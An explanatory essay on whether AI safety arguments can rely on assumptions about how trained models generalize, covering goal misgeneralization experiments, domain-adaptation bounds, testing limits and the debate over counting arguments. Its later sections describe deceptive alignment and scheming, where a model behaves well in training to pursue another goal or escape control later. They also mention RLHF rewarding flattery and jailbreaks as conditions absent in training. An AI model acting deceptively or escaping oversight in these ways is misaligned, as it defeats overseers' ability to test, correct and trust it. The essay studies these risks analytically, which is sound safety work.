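# Can AI safety rest on assumptions about how trained models generalize?

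## Models, training data and the difference between predictors and agents

A generalization assumption is an untested claim about how a trained AI model will behave on inputs that differ in kind from its training data. Arguments for an AI system's safety often rest on such assumptions because developers can't test every input that users will supply. A common assumption is that models that only predict, such as weather models, generalize more safely than models that pursue goals. Judging this assumption requires some understanding of what training does to a model and how much it leaves undetermined.

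### How training works

Most current AI models are neural networks. A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, and each connection between units has a numerical strength, called its weight. The weights and how the units are connected determine the network's output for any input. Developers start with random weights and feed the network examples, using a formula called the loss to measure how far its outputs are from the right ones. A language model estimates which token, a word or piece of a word, comes next. Its usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. For example, the loss is 0.69 if that probability was 0.5, and 0.11 if it was 0.9.

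The training algorithm works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the average loss, and then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step, and a training run repeats the step many times. Nobody writes the resulting rules by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes how an image model learns its features, from edges in the early layers to faces in the deeper ones, through this repeated correction of mistakes.

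Training examples are drawn from the training distribution, which determines which kinds of input appear and how often. The training loss measures errors only on that distribution. Developers usually hold back some examples for testing, which exposes a model that has only memorized its data, but these examples come from the same distribution. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut cites a case where this mattered. Networks trained to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays did worse on images from other hospitals than on held-back images from the first.

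Plaut argues that any system in general use will inevitably encounter inputs from outside its training distribution. An open environment contains more situations than any dataset can cover, and the world keeps changing after the data is collected. Better training does not always help, because the data may not contain the answer. Plaut imagines a robot that learned to make coffee on uncluttered worktops and now has a vase in its way. Everything in its training is compatible with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral.

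The claim does not hold for every system or every failure. Developers could train a system on every possible input if the set is small and fixed. And some failures in use also occurred in training, but either no one noticed them because they were so rare, or the developers saw and accepted them.

### Model space and its regions

Model space is the set of all models that a training process could produce. Each point in it can be either a setting of the weights or an input-output function. If the points are functions, two networks count as the same model when they give the same output for every possible input. The size of the space differs enormously between these two descriptions.

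Two networks with different weights can compute the same function. For example, a neuron might multiply its input by 2, replace any negative result with zero, and pass the result on to be multiplied by 3. For a positive input x, the final output is 6x. Weights of 4 and 1.5 would give the same output for every x. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, also rearranges the weights without changing the function. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that a layer of d neurons has d! such orderings, which is 3,628,800 for ten neurons and about 9 × 10^157 for a hundred. Whether rescaling works depends on the type of neuron, but *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys many more redundancies of this sort, including some in transformers, the architecture behind today's language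 models.

This matters for safety because some people argue that dangerous models are rare, and "rare" depends on what one counts. Reordering neurons alone makes little difference, since it multiplies the number of weight settings that produce a function by the same d! for almost every function. Other redundancies favor some functions over others. If a neuron's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value without effect, so far more of the possible weight settings produce a function that needs only a few neurons than one that needs them all. Random weights will therefore produce some functions much more often than others. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) attributes neural networks' success on new data to this imbalance.

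Such a tendency to find some models rather than others that fit the data equally well is called inductive bias. Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues (2026), in *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries*, isolated the part of this bias that comes from redundancy in the weights. They studied an idealized, noisy form of training that runs until the probabilities of the different functions stop changing. In simple linear networks, redundancy favoured low-rank functions, which are roughly those that use few independent features of the input. In a broader class of networks, it favoured inactive neurons, in some cases so strongly that the probability became concentrated on networks with almost no output. Real training runs may not reach such an equilibrium, and a simple function may not be a safe one. Still, training does not choose evenly among all the functions that fit the data.

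The redundancy described so far is harmless because the networks agree on every input. It becomes a problem when networks agree only on the training inputs. For example, the functions x and x² both fit the training data 0 → 0 and 1 → 1 perfectly, but at x = 2 one gives 2 and the other 4. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that two large networks can likewise perform equally well in training but compute their answers in essentially different ways, and so give different answers on new inputs.

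A region of model space is a group of models that share some property, and the choice of property is up to whoever makes the argument. Three choices recur:

- **Loss.** A loss band contains all the models whose training loss falls within one narrow interval. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, group models this way in their safety argument for "Scientist AI", a proposed system built around a predictor.
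- **Behaviour.** A region might hold every model that refuses to help with a bomb. Its boundary depends on which requests one has in mind, and if they include requests that nobody has yet made, no test can locate it.
- **Internal mechanism.** Models that multiply by working through the digits would belong to one region, and models that recall memorized products to another, even if both score full marks on the training problems.

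Developers can measure loss directly, but they want to know how a model will behave out of distribution. Mechanism is the most plausible link between the two, though it is the hardest of the three to observe. An argument that goes from a region defined by one of these to a region defined by another needs evidence that the two regions coincide, or at least overlap heavily. In the example above, x and x² are in the same loss band, so knowing the band is not enough to tell them apart.

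### Predictors and agents

A predictor outputs estimates of what is true or what comes next, while an agent selects an output because of the outcome it brings about. For example, a chess position might have a move that wins by force but is hard to find, and most club players take a pawn instead. A predictor estimating what a club player will do should put most of the probability on taking the pawn, while an agent that wants to win should play the winning move, even though both can understand the position equally well.

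In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues built a chess model to predict the move a human will play instead of choosing the best move. They first checked whether existing engines could do this. Weakening the engine Stockfish by limiting how far ahead it searched did not make it better at predicting weak players' moves. The strongest versions still predicted best for almost every group of players, even though they played far better chess than those players. The researchers then trained a network called Maia on human games, with no search for winning lines. They made nine versions, for players rated from 1100 to 1900, and each predicted best near the rating it had trained on. Maia predicted human moves more accurately than both engines in the study. A successor, *Maia-2* (2024), covers the whole range of skill with one model.

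If someone plays Maia's most probable move on a real board, Maia becomes an opponent. It mostly seems to be trying to win, because the humans in its data were trying to win. The difference from Stockfish shows up in positions where humans reliably blunder, because Maia's best forecast there is the blunder.

The difference between a predictor and an agent is a matter of degree. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), an overview from the AI safety organization LawZero, bases agency on three properties that each vary by degree: the range of actions open to a system, its intelligence, and its goal-directedness, meaning a preference for some outcomes over others. It classes a chess engine as goal-directed, but not a classifier that learns only to match observed frequencies. Doubling the weight on one category, however, gives the classifier a preference. A system with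 little or no goal-directedness is non-agentic, however much it knows. Of the three properties, goal-directedness bears most on generalization, because a system with a goal may pursue it in situations where nobody intended it to apply.

A non-agentic system may still need a lot of information about agents, because people write text for purposes of their own. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, shows this with a toy encyclopedia. One third of its writers believe one set of propositions, one third believe another, and the rest believe both sets, contradictions included. Andreas trained a small language model on 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, with no labels for the writers. A simple linear test could recover the writer's type 98% of the time from the model's internal state partway through an article. Setting that internal state to the average for the first type made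 the model write propositions of that type 89% of the time. The model as a whole has no consistent beliefs even about its toy world, and Andreas does not conclude that it is an agent, but it can produce the text of a writer who has consistent beliefs.

The same holds for full-scale models. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the opening of a story to a version of Anthropic's Claude that had learned only to predict text. In the story, Linda asks David for a job reference without knowing that he wants the job too. The model continues with David weighing friendship against ambition and writing a lukewarm letter. A model has to represent scheming to predict a schemer well, but this doesn't show that the model itself schemes, and the text alone may not be enough to tell whether it does.

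### How developers make a language model

Language models are trained in stages that reward different things. In the first stage, pretraining, the model starts from random weights and learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The result is a base model. Pretraining does not reward outcomes, because the right answer at each step is already in the text and the model's output cannot change it. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a base model is generally not yet fit for practical use, because it continues documents and may respond to a question with more questions.

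Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It often begins with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good answers. Here too, the model is scored on how closely its output matches a fixed text.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback instead trains the model on responses it writes itself. A judge, either a human or a smaller model that imitates human ratings, scores the responses, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The reward depends on how a response affects the judge, so if judges score flattery highly, training makes flattery more likely. Bengio and colleagues count this as a direct reward for downstream effects.

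Reinforcement learning on tasks goes further in this direction. A program checks the result, such as whether code passes its tests or a sum is right, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the steps that led to a correct result more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to these methods, stresses that such training can only reinforce attempts the model already makes. It also says that developers of reasoning and agent models often skip the preference stage and go straight to tasks with checkable results.

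Developers may then add scaffolding, which is software that gives the finished model tools, memory and a loop for planning and acting. Scaffolding involves no training, but it can make a model with no goals of its own part of a system that pursues a goal.

It is unclear how much of the original predictor survives all this. Marks and colleagues think of an assistant as a character that the underlying model simulates and that post-training refines. They are unsure how complete this picture is, and leave open whether the model has sources of agency outside the character.

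### The form of the argument

Many arguments for the safety of an AI model can be put in three lines:

1. The model behaved well in training and testing.
2. A model that comes out of this training, and behaves well on those inputs, will also behave well on the inputs it meets in use.
3. Therefore the model will be safe in use.

Developers can check the first line. The second is the generalization assumption. Authors often leave it unstated, so the third seems to follow from the first.

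*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines the argument a company might one day make that an AI system doing research inside the company is safe. The system would learn honesty by debating a copy of itself in front of a judge. One claim in the sketch is that good debating implies honesty. Another is that the system will stay about as honest once in use, because the developers would keep training it on the job. A further claim is that the setting can tolerate some errors. Without this claim, even a low error rate that never rose in use would not establish safety, because a single error might be catastrophic. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues do not think anyone could make the full argument convincingly yet.

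People who assume a predictor will generalize safely usually argue that it only estimates, so it has no goal that could differ from the one its developers intended (the failure known as goal misgeneralization). This argument holds only if training produced a predictor and the model keeps working as one on inputs unlike anything in its training data. A low loss doesn't establish either condition, because an agent that made accurate forecasts for its own purposes would have the same loss.

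## Why good results in training do not settle behaviour on new inputs

### Counting the rules that fit

Suppose a bank describes each loan application by ten yes/no features, such as whether the applicant has a job, and wants a rule for approving or rejecting applications. Ten features allow 2^10 = 1,024 different applications. A rule gives one of two answers to each, so there are 2^1,024 possible rules. Each application an expert labels eliminates half the remaining rules. After 1,000 labels, 24 applications are still unlabelled, and 2^24 = 16,777,216 rules agree with every label the expert has given.

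For each of the 24 unlabelled applications, half of those rules approve it and half reject it. Only one rule agrees with the expert on all 24, and only about one in 1,300 gets at least 20 right. The labels cover nearly 98% of the possible applications, yet on their own they give no reason to prefer either answer for any of the rest. If the expert labels 12 more applications as a test and the bank discards every rule that gets one wrong, the 4,096 rules that pass still split evenly on each of the last 12.

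*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a general "no free lunch" theorem. With n possible inputs, k possible answers and m labelled inputs, k^(n−m) functions fit the labels. For any unseen input, equal numbers of these functions give each of the k answers, so any learning algorithm's guess is right for only one in k of them. An algorithm that beats chance on some of these functions must do worse than chance on others.

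Functions that fit the same training data can give different answers on new inputs, even if one of them seems more natural. Suppose that inputs and answers are whole numbers from 0 to 18, and that the training data are 4 → 4, 8 → 8 and 11 → 11. Most people would expect 0 → 0. But the function x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), taking the remainder after division by 19, also fits the data, and it gives 9 at x = 0. This function looks contrived, but the usual advice in learning theory, to choose from a small family of functions, does not rule it out. It belongs to a family of 361, exactly as many as there are straight lines in this setting. Past experience can't settle the choice either, because the same counting applies to a series of learning problems. It is logically possible for simple rules to work on a thousand problems and fail on the next. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that every successful learner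 starts with a bias that did not come from its data.

### "Safe" and "saferous"

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point with the invented word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" give different predictions for emeralds first examined later.

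Ebtekar and colleagues apply this to AI safety. A condition may hold throughout training but stop holding in use. For example, training requests might all be in plain English, while a later user writes in a cipher. A response is "saferous" if it is safe when the condition holds or dangerous when it does not. Because the condition always holds in training, developers who reward only safe responses also reward only saferous ones. Most jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, can be seen as introducing a condition of this kind.

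The argument shows only that the training results can't be the evidence for "safe" over "saferous", because they are identical under both. It gives no more reason to expect a saferous model than a safe one, and it would count equally against the prediction that the sun will rise tomorrow.

### Training does not choose at random

Training has an inductive bias towards simple functions, so networks never learn most of the 16.8 million rules. This bias is why they do far better than chance on held-back data.

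Given this reply, developers can ignore the millions of patternless rules, but they still need a reason to think that training favours the intended rule over the few others that are also easy to learn. Some image classifiers, for example, tell water birds from land birds by whether the background contains water. That rule is simple and fits most photographs, but it fails on a duck in a car park.

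### Agents that learned the wrong goal

In goal misgeneralization, an agent stays competent on new inputs but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations. In its version of the video game CoinRun, the player starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still made its way skilfully to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. The reward was correct throughout, but "go right" and "get the coin" had earned the same reward in every training level.

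This failure is easy to mistake for partial success, because an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the coin in 59.13% of the altered ones, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The researchers thought the difference could come from skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

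Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. This is encouraging, but they knew which two goals they had to separate. The original levels were varied too, but that didn't help because the coin was always at the end of the level.

Two of their other games show different ways for goals to come apart:

- **Colour or shape.** An agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials. Neither choice is a mistake by the standard of the training data, which left open whether "yellow" or "line" was the point.
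- **Means or end.** An agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key made sense. With twice as many keys as chests, the agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning. They count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the model is capable of the intended task in the new setting, which separates a wrong goal from a lack of skill. One of their agents learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which was a lack of skill. When they instead replaced the expert with a partner that always visited the spheres in a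 wrong order, the agent followed the partner skilfully and kept collecting penalties, even though it could observe them and would have done better by standing still.

Shah and colleagues give an example involving Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Its prompt contained ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. In each, the computer asked the user for the values of exactly two unknowns and then answered. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns. But given 6 + 2, it generated a request for the value of 6, even though the prompt included an instruction to answer once all the values were known. Its behaviour fitted the goal "ask at least one question first", and the ten examples were consistent with both that goal and the intended one. Whether "goal" is the right word for a text predictor is debatable, but Shah and colleagues define the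 term by behaviour alone and don't claim that the model contains a representation of a goal.

An agent can also create the new inputs itself. In another of their experiments, an agent earned rewards for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster was always better. Once it became skilled, it cleared the forest in most runs and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned restraint. The agent's own improvement had changed its environment while it was still learning, whereas a finished model meets new conditions after training ends.

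Standard reinforcement learning maximizes average reward, so levels where two goals call for different behaviour have little effect if they are rare. An alternative is to minimize the worst-case expected regret, where regret is the gap between the reward an agent gets in a level and the most it could have got. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralization, as formally defined there, can occur under the standard objective but not under this one. In grid-world tests, existing regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, though they did not always find a policy that met the objective. The worst case can include only levels that the training process can generate, so developers still have to ensure that these include levels where the goals call for different behaviour.

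In the largest study of this kind, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested whether researchers can predict which goal an agent will acquire. They trained agents to find an object of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross, in 8 × 8 mazes. Twelve agents learned one target each, and 96 learned one target and then another. The researchers then put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first. They tested each agent 100 times on each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, some of which had colours or shapes that were new to the agent.

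Training did not require the agents to choose consistently between such objects, but they mostly did. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to score each object for each agent. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had seen the opposite with their yellow gem, even though both teams trained agents on images with the same learning algorithm. Agents within Brown and Young's study also differed, as the one trained on a red cross mainly sought crosses, while the one trained on a red diamond mainly sought red things. A general statement such as "networks prefer shape" therefore does not reliably predict what a particular agent will seek.

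Agents also kept preferences from earlier training. One that learned to find a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds. If the two targets shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it much less about the new one. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross mostly became more interested in red. This matters for language models because their developers often hope that a late stage of training will overwrite what an earlier one taught.

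Brown and Young then built a simple model that tracks ten numbers, one for the value of each colour and shape, and simulates how each training stage would change them. Across 298 agents, including some from further training sequences, it correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of clear cases, compared with 77.28% for a version that considered only the last stage. The method also carried over from agents with one training stage to agents with two. This is progress, because it predicts behaviour on new inputs from the training history. But the researchers had to fit the model to choices observed in the same kind of maze where they wanted to predict behaviour, and they knew in advance that colour and shape were the features that mattered. They used one type of network, one learning algorithm and one training run per sequence.

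### A bound on the error, and the term nobody can measure

Mathematicians have tried to limit how much worse a model can do when its inputs change. The best-known result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns models that answer yes or no. Such a model, h, learns from a source distribution S and then works on a target distribution T:

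error on T ≤ error on S + ½ d(S, T) + λ

For the pneumonia detector described earlier, S covers X-rays from the hospital that supplied its training data, and T covers those from another hospital. Its error on S is the share of the first hospital's X-rays that it gets wrong.

The divergence d(S, T) measures how different the two hospitals' X-rays are, relative to this class of models. Any two models in the class disagree on some fraction of the X-rays at each hospital. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two fractions, over all pairs of models.

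The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single model in the class achieves at the two hospitals, where combined error is the model's error at the first hospital plus its error at the second. The model that achieves this minimum is written h*.

The bound follows from three inequalities. The detector's error at the second hospital is at most the error of h* there plus the rate at which the two models disagree there. That disagreement rate is at most their disagreement rate at the first hospital plus half the divergence. Their disagreement rate at the first hospital is at most the sum of their errors at that hospital. If the detector's error on S is 2%, half the divergence is 5% and λ is 3%, the detector gets at most 10% of the second hospital's X-rays wrong.

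Developers can estimate the divergence without any diagnoses from the second hospital. They train a classifier to tell which hospital an X-ray came from, and the better it does, the larger the estimated divergence. Because the estimate uses a limited number of X-rays, the bound must include an allowance for sampling error, which shrinks as the number of X-rays grows.

They can't estimate λ this way, because it includes the error of h* at the second hospital, and finding that error requires correct diagnoses from there. Suppose a certain shadow usually means pneumonia at the first hospital and an old scar at the second. The images could look the same, with a divergence of zero, but no model would do well at both. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes λ as a measure of the capacity to adapt, which must be small for the bound to be useful. *On Learning Invariant Representation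 for Domain Adaptation* (2019) adds that λ is usually intractable to compute for the kinds of model people use. Someone with enough diagnoses from the second hospital could measure the detector's error directly.

The loan example shows what happens when the class of models is very large. Let S be the 1,000 labelled applications and T the other 24, and let the class contain every rule. Then λ is zero, because the correct rule is in the class. But two rules can agree on all 1,000 and disagree on all 24, so half the divergence is 1, and the bound permits an error of 100%. A smaller class reduces the divergence but may leave out the correct rule, which raises λ. Large neural networks can approximate almost any function, so they are closer to the case where the bound is useless. They may still do well on new inputs, because the bound holds for every model in the class and doesn't depend on which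 one training tends to find.

### What a clean test record supports

Testing on labelled target inputs avoids these difficulties. If a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that it passes 10,000 independent trials is (1 − p)^10,000, which is about 5% for p = 0.03%. So if a model passes all 10,000, its developers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.03%.

If a model completes 10,000 test trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate on similar inputs is below about 3 in 10,000. This is a useful result for a spelling checker, but a system that handles a million requests a day could still fail 300 times a day. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing that failures are rarer than one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. The graders also have to recognize failures, and if they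 miss half of them, the limit doubles.

A bigger problem is that the calculation applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. If 1% of real requests are of a kind the tests never included, the model could fail on all of them. Its overall failure rate could then be about 1.03%, over thirty times the limit the tests seemed to support, and more tests of the old kind would not reveal it. Attackers make this worse by searching for inputs on which the model fails. For widely used general systems, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that standard testing can't provide assurance of safety.

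Developers can respond by widening the tests, and often should. A few well-chosen examples can help a lot, as the 2% of levels with a moved coin show. This works as long as someone thinks of the relevant variation, can produce it, and can accept the consequences if the model fails.

### Inputs that nobody can safely try

In some cases, developers cannot risk a failure. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes" in the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*. Carlsmith divides inputs into safe ones, on which developers can let a model misbehave and learn from the failure, and dangerous ones, which give the model a real opportunity to escape human control. Developers want to know that the model won't take that opportunity. They could test this directly by giving it one, but if the model takes it, they may not get to correct the error.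 They therefore have to train and test on safe inputs and hope that good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones.

Carlsmith does not think that this alone makes the problem hopeless. We can be confident that a good friend wouldn't commit murder given the chance, without ever having given them the chance. Engineers landed people on the moon on the first attempt. And a model only needs to behave well on the dangerous inputs it will meet, not on every conceivable one. The comparisons with the friend and the moon landing are reassuring only up to a point, because confidence in a friend draws on long experience of other people, including many who did have the chance, and the engineers could use well-tested physics to predict how a rocket would behave in places where they hadn't flown it. We have no comparable body of knowledge about trained models.

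Several things make it harder to predict an AI's behaviour on new inputs from its behaviour on inputs that are safe to test. Even on safe inputs, developers may be unable to judge complicated behaviour, or may be able to judge it but not correct it. They also cannot test models on some safe inputs, such as a task that takes years or a world in which someone has cured cancer. Fewer inputs are safe as models improve, because a model that is very good at hacking or manipulation could do harm in ordinary settings. Nobody yet understands the internal workings of models well enough to make up for the missing tests.

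The worst complication is deceptive alignment, in which a model with a different goal behaves well in training so that it can pursue that goal later. The good behaviour ends when a real opportunity arrives. More tests on safe inputs would then produce more good behaviour but no more information about what the model would do on dangerous ones.

Carlsmith thinks the rest of the problem becomes much easier if developers can rule out such deception. They could run huge numbers of cheap experiments, and practise the move from safe to dangerous inputs by training a model on one group of safe inputs and checking how it behaves on a very different group. A first success on dangerous inputs would also be evidence that the approach works, although developers would still have only one try at each new kind of dangerous input.

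## Arguments from which models training is likely to find

Since tests on safe inputs can't expose deceptive alignment, some researchers ask instead how likely training is to produce it, which depends on inductive bias. Some have concluded that deception is the default outcome, and others that it is hardly worth worrying about.

### Three kinds of model that pass every test

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, makes the case for danger. Hubinger assumes that developers will eventually train models in environments so hard and varied that a model can do well only if it fully understands what they want. In CoinRun, for example, they would keep moving the coin until an agent that merely went right did badly. Every model that survives such training does what the developers want during training, but it could do so for different reasons:

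- An internally aligned model has the intended goal built into it.
- A corrigibly aligned model has a pointer to the intended goal. It aims to find out what the developers want and then do it.
- A deceptively aligned model has some other long-term goal and is only playing along for now.

Hubinger compares them to three people who follow the Bible perfectly. Jesus shares God's values, Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible says, and Blaise Pascal wants to stay out of hell.

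Hubinger then considers training with high and low path dependence. When path dependence is high, separate runs of the same training process can produce models that generalize differently, depending on what each one happened to learn early. When it is low, all runs reach essentially the same solution. These are the ends of a continuum, and Hubinger leans slightly towards the low end.

### If the path matters

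Under high path dependence, a type of model is likely if training can reach it in a few steps that each improve performance a lot. All three types start with the model learning rough proxies for the intended goal, such as going right, while its knowledge of the world grows.

Training would produce an internally aligned model only if it perfected the model's proxies before the model understood that it was in training. Becoming deceptive would then not improve the model's performance, so the model would stay aligned. Hubinger thinks this order is very unlikely if the goal is complex. Refining a proxy and learning more about the world both bring diminishing returns, so training should improve the two together. If either comes first, knowledge of the world probably does, since developers use far more computing power for pretraining than for fine-tuning.

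Suppose instead that the model comes to understand its training while its proxies are still flawed. It then knows more about what the developers want than its proxies reflect, and it would perform better if training replaced them with a pointer to that knowledge. This is how a model could become corrigibly aligned, but the hard part is getting the pointer to refer to the right thing. A duckling follows the first thing it sees, which is usually its mother but can be a person. Similarly, a model might aim to do whatever one particular employee says. Each such mistake lowers performance in some training environment, and training has to correct them all.

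The route to deception starts from the same gap between knowledge and proxies, but training only has to extend the proxies in time, not correct them. A model that wanted coins in the current level now wants coins forever. If it understands its training, its best plan is to do exactly what the developers want for now and collect coins later. Its performance immediately becomes as good as its understanding allows. After that, its goal no longer affects its score, so training no longer pushes the goal to change. Hubinger thinks this is the shortest and easiest of the three routes.

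That judgement depends on the sizes of steps that nobody has measured. A longer time horizon lowers the loss only if the model already knows that it is in training, can plan far ahead and can work out that obedience now will benefit it later. If it lacks any of these, wanting future coins might distract it from the current level. Hubinger also compares one plausible route to each type instead of adding up all the routes, and says there may be other types besides these three.

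### If only the destination matters

Under low path dependence, the outcome of training depends on general properties of the candidate models. Hubinger looks at simplicity (how few bits it takes to specify a model's algorithm in its weights) and speed (how little computation the algorithm needs to run).

To compare the types for simplicity, Hubinger imagines a model as a combination of knowledge about the world, a planning procedure and an objective. Every type needs much the same knowledge and planning, so they differ mainly in the objective. An internally aligned model has to store the whole intended goal, and a corrigibly aligned one has to store a pointer that always identifies that goal correctly. A deceptive model only has to store some long-term goal, which can be as simple as getting coins. It can work out what the developers want while it runs, so its weights don't have to describe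 the intended goal. A more complicated intended goal therefore doesn't make the deceptive model longer, and beyond some level of complexity the deceptive model is the simplest.

Hubinger also makes this argument by counting. There is essentially one way for a model to have exactly the intended goal and there are several ways for it to point at that goal, but a huge number of goals would give it a reason to behave as intended during training.

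The honest models are faster, because before it starts on a task, a deceptive model has to reason from its own goal to the conclusion that it should pursue the developers' goal for now. Whether this speed advantage outweighs the deceptive model's advantage in simplicity depends on how strongly real training favours each property.

### The same count predicts that networks never generalize

Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* sets out a similar counting argument, using "schemer" for a deceptively aligned model. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, while a schemer can have almost any goal. So there are "more" schemers, and other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

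Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalize. Their example is a network trained on 992 problems to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that get all 992 problems right is 19,999^99,999,008, which has over 430 million digits. The share of these functions that get even half of the other problems right is too small for standard mathematical software to compute. Yet networks trained on this task do generalize to problems they haven't seen. The reasoning also implies that larger networks should generalize worse, because they can represent more bad functions, but in practice they usually generalize better.

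Tom Goldstein and colleagues found networks that classified their training data almost perfectly but did badly on new examples. They did this by adding a term to the loss that rewarded mistakes on held-back examples. The resulting networks scored below 53% on a test where guessing would score 50%, while ordinary training reached a network that scored 98.5%. Many of the bad networks had weights similar to that network's, so training avoids a large number of bad models near the one it finds.

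Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give all possibilities the same probability if we have no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities it gives depend on how we divide up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two endpoints at random on the circumference, 1/2 if we pick a random point on a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. Each method treats a different set of possibilities as equally likely, so the question has no answer until we specify how to choose the chord.

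One objection in the discussion of that essay is that friendly goals would be rare under almost any reasonable way of dividing up the possibilities. The author replies that this is just another counting argument, this time about ways of counting, and compares it with biology. Perhaps only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution often produces legs because it doesn't pick sequences at random.

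### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger replied in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay that a sound count doesn't predict memorization. Hubinger proposes counting programs instead of functions, which gives more weight to functions that have short programs. If some data points lie on a straight line, for example, many programs compute that line, because anyone can add comments or other useless text to the shortest one. Counting functions would find only one that is the line and a great many that memorize the points and do something arbitrary everywhere else.

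The loan example from earlier shows how much difference this makes. The bank had 24 unlabelled applications and 2^24 = 16,777,216 rules that fitted all its labels. Suppose a program for the intended rule takes 10 bits and a program for any other rule takes 40: the same 10 bits, 6 to mark the start of a list of exceptions, and 24 for the list itself, one for the answer to each unlabelled application.

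With equal weights, the intended rule has one chance in 16,777,216. Suppose instead that each rule has a weight of 2^−L, where L is the length of its program in bits. The intended rule then gets 2^−10, and the other rules together get about 2^24 × 2^−40 = 2^−16, so the intended rule is 64 times as likely as all of them combined. The 24 bits needed to specify an exception list cancel the 2^24 possible lists, so the factor of 64, or 2^6, comes from the 6 bits of overhead.

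Giving equal weight to every 40-bit string produces these unequal weights on functions, if anything after the end of a program has no effect. The intended rule leaves 30 bits spare, so 2^30 strings compute it, whereas only one string computes each of the other rules.

Weighting by length removes the absurd prediction about memorization, but it doesn't always favour the intended model. Suppose the intended goal takes 30 bits to specify, while a deceptive model needs 12 bits to behave as intended during training and 20 bits to specify one of 2^20 possible goals. The deceptive models then have a combined weight of 2^20 × 2^−32 = 2^−12, which is 262,144 times the intended model's weight of 2^−30. But if the intended goal takes only 8 bits, the intended model's weight is 2^−8, which is 16 times the combined weight of the deceptive models.

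| Comparison | Equal weights | Weights of 2^−L |
|---|---|---|
| Intended loan rule (10 bits) against all the others (40 bits each) | Others, 16,777,215 to 1 | Intended, 64 to 1 |
| Complex intended goal (30 bits) against deceptive models (32 bits each) | Deceptive, 1,048,576 to 1 | Deceptive, 262,144 to 1 |
| Simple intended goal (8 bits) against deceptive models (32 bits each) | Deceptive, 1,048,576 to 1 | Intended, 16 to 1 |

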